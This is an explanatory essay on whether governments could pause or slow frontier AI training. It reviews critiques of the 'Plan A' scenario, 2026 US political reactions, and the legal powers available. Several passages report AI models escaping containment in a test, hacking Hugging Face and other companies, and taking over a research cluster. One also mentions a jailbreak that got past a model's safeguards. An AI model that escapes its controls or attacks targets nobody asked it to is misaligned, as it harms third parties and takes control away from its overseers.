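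In some parts of the story, readers can't easily tell what the authors expect from what they hope for. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, calls the result "selective optimism". Canada is an example. The exercise requires it to behave believably, but Kyle Corbitt, another critic, cannot see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres on their land because it makes them a soft target for the United States. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors say they wish they had separated description from recommendation better, which is partly why they published a supplement on their assumptions.

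### Who decides what may be trained?

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy each other's compute, but gives much less detail on how they would settle disputes. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which lets AI keep learning after its release. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety testing, which relies on examining a model before people use it. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The US President phones Xi Jinping, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries ban a training practice once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

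The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is supposed to do. Two powers with one vote each will often tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. If the phone call fails, the only options left in the scenario are shouting and destroying a growing share of both economies.

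One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that a leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite danger from a rival to reduce a vague one from AI. The critic added that China might switch off everyone's chips for an unrelated advantage, for instance if its own economy depended on them less. Nuclear deterrence also works partly because radar shows when missiles are in the air, the critic argued, whereas detecting dangerous training depends on the judgment of experts who disagree.

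The author's reply doesn't really address this point. Even if the deal would make the world much safer, governments could still refuse to sign it.

Kokotajlo gives a partial answer in his interview by comparing the deal with the American–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when staff on both sides were in constant contact even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each capital working out problems as they arise. That would probably settle many technical disputes before they reached a president. But the wartime allies had no doubt about who the enemy was, whereas the continual-learning dispute is about whether there is any danger at all.

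The monitoring also raises a domestic problem, because auditors can't check what chips are doing without some access to the data passing through them. The scenario would allow the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide to serve customers without keeping their data, and another 100 million to do so with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. As many as 100 billion would run with no such guarantee. If most of the economy depends on AI by then, governments could read almost everything. An author replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of the chips were private. The authors also argue that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public see what regulators are doing. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists surveillance among the most common objections to the plan, so a president would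 need an answer to it.

### Should the research be open?

Under a proposal called total research transparency, anyone could read a company's training code and see the results of its experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. The proposal's rationale is that governments can't agree on detailed safety rules unless outsiders understand the research, and that no single regulator should have to judge that research alone.

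Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains the attraction of transparency in *Total research transparency would be nice*. She had just helped assess the risk of losing control of AI at several leading companies. Her team had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months afterward, until the redactions were decided, only a small group at METR could discuss what the companies had disclosed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

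Cotra argues that open research would let scientists find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. It would also make enforcement easier, since researchers at rival companies could spot a violation and would have a strong incentive to report it. The rules could be a little vague, because outsiders could object when a company violated the spirit of them. But she also says that the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and that the United States would give away much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors instead.

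Publishing the research could also weaken the controls. A limit on compute becomes less restrictive as methods improve, and methods have usually spread through open publication. One participant in a discussion of Plan A with the AI Futures Project gave the example of Google, which published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic then built on it. He would do the opposite of Plan A and restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with criminal penalties for sharing it. Otherwise, he fears, somebody will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres will no longer matter.

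Plan A has some protection against this. Its ceiling applies to a model's capability, so a lawful company can't get round it by training more efficiently. Regulators can also ban a dangerous line of research. Companies also have less reason to look for better methods if competitors can copy them at once. This discourages safety research too, so Plan A proposes subsidies to make up for it. A covert project would benefit most from published methods, since it could use them without obeying the ceiling.

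A co-author tries to estimate that risk in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The calculation assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which ends up in the weights. If 67% of the algorithms and data and 10% of the weights leak to covert projects, those projects get about 38% of all progress. (The essay's table labels the 67% as the share *defended*, but the total only works if it is the share that leaks.) With strict secrecy, the figure falls to 7%. Strict secrecy would also keep nearly all safety-relevant information from the public, while full transparency would let about 90% of it through. An intermediate system, in which isolated auditors send out redacted reports, would leak 24% of progress and let 40% of the safety information reach the public.

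These are one advocate's guesses, but they make the trade clear. Whether it is a good one depends mostly on how much can be done with few chips. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. If better algorithms mainly help those with large clusters, the risk of openness looks acceptable. If somebody finds a method that works on a small cluster, secrecy would be safer, but only for a while, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the method and each could use it without telling the other.

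### Stopping for longer, or making fewer chips

Many people who fear superintelligence would rather not raise the ceiling at all. The authors call this alternative Plan S, for "shut it all down". In their preferred version, governments first stop companies from making frontier AI more capable, and the world then spends several years working out a safe way forward before anyone resumes. They consider this a serious option that might even be better than Plan A.

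They prefer Plan A to a long shutdown mainly because they don't expect a deal to last. The American–Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. One co-author puts the chance that an AI slowdown breaks down or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%. If that is right, a pause needs to produce something useful before it ends, and Plan A uses the time to develop AI systems that can do safety research much faster than people can. A long shutdown would also give a covert project more time to catch up, and a hidden cluster would be a bigger advantage if everyone else had given up their chips.

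Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees about what the AI researchers would achieve. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and continue when they should stop. But he doesn't think attempting Plan A would have to be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he would consider its best result. That switch would require a second far-sighted decision, at a time when AI was making people rich.

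A contributor to Plan A favours another approach, which he calls "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic progress continue more slowly. He thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reaches a similar position in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The tinder is the compute that accumulates during the deal, which in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the essay's estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster), or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A commenter on LessWrong replied that some experiments take a week however many chips you have. The one-day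 figure is therefore hard to believe, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments with less time than they had before the deal.

Davidson doubts that mutual destruction would solve this. Plan A works only if each side is willing to strike, whereas nuclear deterrence persuades each side not to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own, along with the chip factories and robots that by this time would make up most of its economy. It would also still be behind, because the Americans could have copied their new weights to safety beforehand. China might well prefer to join the race.

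He would start by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That has two serious drawbacks. Software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and progress through software may produce models whose reasoning humans can't read. With more chips, companies can use less efficient designs that reason in plain language. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he points out that governments can later lift a ban on data centres, while demolishing thousands of profitable ones would be very hard. This is a strong argument for restricting chips first, at least until somebody has shown that the destruction scheme would work. But it would sacrifice some of the growth that helps keep voters in favour of the deal.

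Davidson also worries that the deal would strengthen China relative to the United States. Before the deal, the United States holds 80% of the world's compute and China 8%. By 2040, according to Davidson's figures from the scenario, the shares are 35% and 20%, and both countries have the same algorithms. Davidson still sympathises with the plan because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. A president who cares most about beating China would find the plan harder to accept.

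China behaves similarly in the two stories. In both, it is behind and has reason to want a deal. The American leaders in *AI 2027* turn down its offers, while the president in Plan A makes the first move towards a deal.

| Assumption | *AI 2027* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Stay ahead of China | Keep control of AI, even if China catches up |
| Warning time | Eight months from Agent-2's demonstration to the committee's vote, with signs of misalignment only in the last weeks | Repeated incidents and a whole election campaign before the deal |
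| Institutional speed | The White House acts through contracts and a committee, and Congress and the courts are too slow to stop OpenBrain | A new president makes the deal in 2029, and the country keeps to it until 2040 |
| China | Steals weights, then seeks a pause that Washington refuses | Accepts inspections because it is behind, and may hide some chips |

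## Would political leaders put restraint ahead of winning?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower progress. President Trump rejected the idea the next day because he wanted to stay ahead of China, as the president in *AI 2027* does.

Neither *AI 2027* nor Plan A predicted that the leading companies would be the ones asking.

### Washington after the Hugging Face hack

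In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The first official reaction was to monitor the situation, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump said he was looking at controls, but the main policy in place was still a June plan to test models with advanced hacking skills before their release, according to Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). Companies could decline the tests, and the administration hadn't explained how they would work. By then, Anthropic had found that its own models had hacked into three companies.

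The White House can act quickly against an AI company when it wants to. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that in June the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. But the ban, imposed under export control law, only took products off the market, and Anthropic had already fallen out with the government by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A serious response to the Hugging Face hack would have had to govern how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models.

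Congress reacted faster, at least in proposing laws and opening inquiries. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July and that more proposals followed in early September, including a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and said it was "reckless" of the company to continue testing after noticing the models' behaviour. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated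 and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public anger. House members had asked for OpenAI's internal logs by 24 August, and the company handed over only some of them, a week late. Most AI bills never get even a committee vote. Congress has a poor record on technology generally, and AP cites a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety that has stalled repeatedly. The House went into recess on 17 September until after the elections.

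Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the hack did more to build support for action in Congress than anything except the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, in September. The hack also helped persuade the head of Anthropic that his own industry had to slow down, but it did not persuade the president.

### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI wanted these to include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, none of which would limit training.

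Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

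Amodei proposed to put outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, for which they would need government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

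*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. These endorsements were limited. Altman promised to match the first step, the embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. That would delay releases without slowing the race inside the laboratories.

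When reporters asked Trump about an AI slowdown on 13 September, he said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that he allowed for some guardrails but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that won't happen. The next day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the whole thing a hoax. He also said the government had to act prudently, "but that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry," according to Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

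Huang made a milder case. He praised Coxon's courage and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, but he considered predictions of doom unscientific. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, he argues that the panic has created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He also said any laboratory that felt out of control could pause voluntarily.

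Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, found that by 22 September Trump and his officials were consistently citing the fear of Chinese dominance when they argued for fewer rules. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because it had failed internal safety standards. The next day, Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

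In the one-page accord, each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated the matter as more or less settled, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The text leaves room to turn the promises into law later, but even then the law would require audits and would not limit training.

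### Do Trump and Amodei want different things?

Despite the insults, Amodei shares Trump's aim of keeping America ahead. He argues that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up the lead, whereas Trump thinks that slowing down would sacrifice the lead to prevent something that won't happen. When Amodei published an outline of possible legislation at the end of November, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So even the most prominent advocate of slowing down doesn't put restraint ahead of winning.

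80,000 Hours estimates that China is six and a half months behind the United States. If that is roughly right, the United States could not slow down alone for the year or two Amodei has in mind and expect to stay ahead unless Chinese progress slowed too. ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese laboratories depend on American advances therefore matters a great deal to his case. A president who accepted it could slow down while still caring mostly about winning. But the Chinese government has rejected a slowdown, which makes the argument harder to win support for.

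### Slowing down without permission

Sacks gave the most detailed reply to Amodei in a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House "AI czar". He told the companies to "go ahead", arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can stop building their unreleased models if those models scare them. In his view, they don't need a regulator, an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police competitors who are further behind. He also questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

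Each company can do something alone. OpenAI withheld a model, and Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that waited much longer by itself, such as a year, would lose customers and researchers to the other, which is why Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Sacks rejected the waiver as a licence to form a cartel, yet in the same post he wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. Antitrust law might forbid exactly that kind of agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, using the companies' own public statements as evidence. The suit may well fail, but it gives a cautious company lawyer one more reason to advise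 against talking to competitors.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability gives companies a good reason to make the models they sell more predictable, but it is poorly suited to the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release. Companies also could not pay for the largest disasters Amodei describes.

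Sacks also accused the companies of regulatory capture, meaning they want rules that protect them from newer rivals. Some people who favour regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants to stop trusting the industry to police itself, which implies more government control than Sacks would accept.

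The theory doesn't explain why Musk didn't object, since Sacks's own account of a duopoly puts Musk's company behind. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The same rules seem unlikely to both entrench Anthropic and bankrupt it.

Lobbying is probably better evidence of motive than essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), liked much of Amodei's November outline but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong bills. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out what Amodei wants Congress to pass, and he has promised to make it one of his top priorities.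 Someone in Congress could write the bill he describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### What do voters want?

Most Americans seem to want more caution than the president does. Wiblin cites polling, without naming the pollsters, in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

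The results are lopsided, but the first question, as he describes it, offers a choice between speed and "safety rules". Someone could choose safety rules while thinking of incident reports or tests before release. A question about capping the size of training runs, or about slowing down while China continues, might get a very different answer. The results are good evidence that voters would tolerate slower progress, but weak evidence that they would support any particular policy for slowing it.

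The public also distrusts the institutions that would have to carry out strict controls. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI, 60% didn't trust the companies, and 40% expected AI to hurt society. Townhall uses the figures to argue for competition and against a central regulator. Supporters of strict controls would have to persuade many people who fear AI to give more power over it to a government they distrust.

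Opposition to data centres is a more immediate political force. It became a flashpoint in midterm races in both parties, as communities worried about electricity bills, water and land, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). A resident's objection to a data centre's power demand applies whether the chips train a new model or answer customers' questions, so it doesn't imply support for limits on training. A developer could satisfy that resident by paying for a new power station or by building in another state, and neither would slow AI down much. The opposition might still help Tom Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres before limiting capabilities, which would have local supporters who have never thought about superintelligence. Trump, however, has criticised states that refuse permits.

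### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November by a much larger margin than forecasters expected. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Trump's party. That is a high ranking for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections, but it also means that most of those voters were more concerned about other things.

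A minority of senators can use the filibuster to block a vote on a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to hold it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | At least 250 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 60 | 218 |
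| Republicans needed to pass it | 4 | None |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed to override | 11 of 44 | Up to 40 of 185 |

Winning four Republican senators looks attainable. Wiblin names three who have already led on AI: Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. Even if all three voted to override a veto, eight more would have to defy a president of their own party who calls the issue a hoax. About a fifth of House Republicans would have to do the same. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes for strong rules at today's level of concern, and thinks that a bill weak enough to pass might not be especially useful. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he will still have the veto after this Congress ends.

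Congress has ways round it. It can attach provisions to bills that a president would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and Wiblin suggests using one to fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Senators can reject nominees, and committees can make company staff answer questions under oath. Wiblin would first have committees ask for the full story of how a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, which he says the public still doesn't know.

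One of his suggestions comes close to a strict control. He believes that the Chinese government can steal model weights from American companies, and thinks Congress could order the companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Members could vote for this even if they didn't care about losing control of AI. The order would limit training to stay ahead of China, so it may be the limit most likely to get through Washington before 2029. It would effectively end once the companies met the standard.

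### Money and military power

The incentives to keep going are large, and a president feels most of them directly. By Townhall's figure, companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. Anthropic's draft share prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out the awkwardness of companies asking to slow down while raising money to build faster. All this investment would also make restraint expensive for a government. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on worries that a slowdown might reduce spending on AI. Trump described AI to Huang that day as "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

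Tech companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc, a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have given it $12 million since Trump's second inauguration. Critics on the left and the right told Reuters that ties like these explain his weak response to the hacks. That may be true, but the donors don't all want the same policy, since OpenAI asks for mandatory rules. Trump also revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 and has held the same position since, so donors may be rewarding his position as much as shaping it.

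Military advantage is harder to measure. The government's quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how much it wants unrestricted military use of these models. Officials worry about models that can break into computer systems, but they also want to be the first to have them as weapons. Scott Alexander expected AI hacking to make a pause less likely for this reason, and nothing Trump did in September contradicts him.

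### What might change a president's mind?

By the end of September, Trump had seen AI agents from several companies hack into other firms, a researcher resign publicly, and the heads of most leading laboratories ask to slow down. He responded with a voluntary accord. The hacking was a warning shot, an incident that shows the danger before the damage is irreversible. It seems to have failed as a warning partly because nobody was hurt, which Amodei concedes made it easy to dismiss.

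Wiblin guesses that it will take something at least as shocking to change Trump's position or override his veto. The mildest event on his list is another hack, in which the AI shows that it is seeking long-term power or interrupts services that ordinary people use. The worst include an attack that disables critical infrastructure, an AI that nobody can fully shut down, and a pandemic caused by AI. The Straits Times adds a failure at a financial institution and deception in an election. Wiblin thinks that after a severe event, willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater than today, and voters might want the government to interfere with AI companies for its own sake. He advises people to draft good legislation now, because the legislators who take it up after such an event will know less about the subject.

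Damage from AI may not be enough to make a leader choose restraint, because the response also depends on whom he blames. If hackers working for China used an AI to black out an American city, the obvious response for a president would be to build a stronger AI. It would be much harder to justify racing if an American model caused the blackout by itself and kept going after its developer tried to stop it. The June ban on Anthropic's models suggests that the choice also depends on the remedy. Trump acted within his own powers, against a specific danger, at little cost to the industry as a whole. A limit on training would be costly from the first day, and he would need to believe that the danger came from AI itself, which he has said will never take over.

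## What powers could a government use to stop a training run?

Congress has never passed a law for stopping an AI training run, so a president who wanted to stop one would have to stretch a law meant for something else. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting security flaws, so a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) could give any Fable customer something close to the restricted model.

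Amazon told the government that it had found a jailbreak. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic failed to respond seriously. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. He backed the order with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

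Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, the jailbreak had found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence with which to check either account.

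On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended this to their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required Anthropic to get approval before releasing a model.

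Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. The government seems not to have needed a legal order, though OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products overnight.

### How an export letter reached a chatbot

Under export controls, a company normally checks its product, the destination and the buyer against published rules, and applies for a licence if they require one. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment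 to China, often before it publishes a broader rule. These letters are quick because officials don't have to write a regulation first.

The law firm Mayer Brown analysed the letter's legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule against diverting goods to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both are real powers, but the firm found several novelties in how he used them:

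- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.
- Fable's customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, but they never receive a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, Commerce said that this kind of remote access is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it.
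- The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner everywhere.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the use of export law unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and House members questioned Commerce in a letter about this new use of its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

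The order lasted only 18 days, which left the courts little time to rule. Anthropic disagreed with it but obeyed the same day. Few executives would risk prosecution to test a legal theory, so a president could probably get weeks of compliance from an order that a judge would eventually strike down. A halt meant to last for years would need a much stronger legal basis.

### Access to a model is not training

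Lutnick's order governed who could use two finished models. Anthropic could keep training their successors throughout the 18 days, and its American employees could still use Mythos to help. Even a permanent ban would have reduced the company's revenue but not limited the size of its next run.

Export law could restrict who works on a training run. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese or Canadian colleague in the same office, the law can treat that as an export to the colleague's country. Mayer Brown points out that foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences under a broad reading of the June letter. The department could then remove every foreign researcher from a project by refusing those licences. This might slow a run badly, but American staff could still finish it. When Americans train a model in an American data centre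 and show it to nobody else, there is no obvious export to control.

### What older laws could do

In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to merge the country's AI projects. The act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence. A president could order so much computing time for government projects that a company had no chips left for its own training run. There is also some precedent for rationing, since officials used the act during the Korean War to limit how much steel, copper and aluminium went into civilian goods.

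The US president could use the Defense Production Act more easily to win an AI race than to stop one. It is easy to argue that moving 100,000 chips from a chatbot company to a military AI project helps national defence. It is harder to justify using a law about production to keep the same chips idle because the next model might escape human control. A court might accept this during an obvious emergency, since the act defines national defence broadly, but the president would also have to show that the chips were scarce and essential before controlling their distribution in the civilian market. Seizing a data centre without authority from any statute would go against a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though the country was at war.

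In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A later president could restore the reports, so that the government would at least know which runs existed. The act can also protect companies from antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. A president who wanted the leading laboratories to slow down together might be able to use this protection, if the companies were willing, instead of asking Congress for the waiver Amodei wants.

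Emergency economic powers depend on a foreign connection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to cut off a foreign company that rents American chips, or to block foreign money for a project. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the law to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The law would be much harder to use against an American company training a model in Texas. Government lawyers could cite foreign investors' stakes in the leading companies, but they would still have to present a danger created by Americans as a foreign threat.

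The government can also put pressure on companies as a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for excluding a supplier from defence work. The designation was part of a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, which is described in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic kept developing models and released Fable 5 to the public less than four months later. A company with customers worldwide can survive losing the Pentagon's business. Pressure on the cloud companies that rent it chips might work better, since firms such as Amazon and Microsoft have large government contracts and might withdraw the computing power if Washington pushed hard enough.

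Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the Anthropic letter, gives officials no power over training. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), companies may offer the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking skills before showing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for the development or release of new models. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick could still impose a licence requirement under export law. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A company whose training run the government might want to stop would have good reason to decline.

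### A power to suspend development

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require reports on internal models, would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest companies would have to hire licensed outside auditors, who would report any such risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous model before its release.

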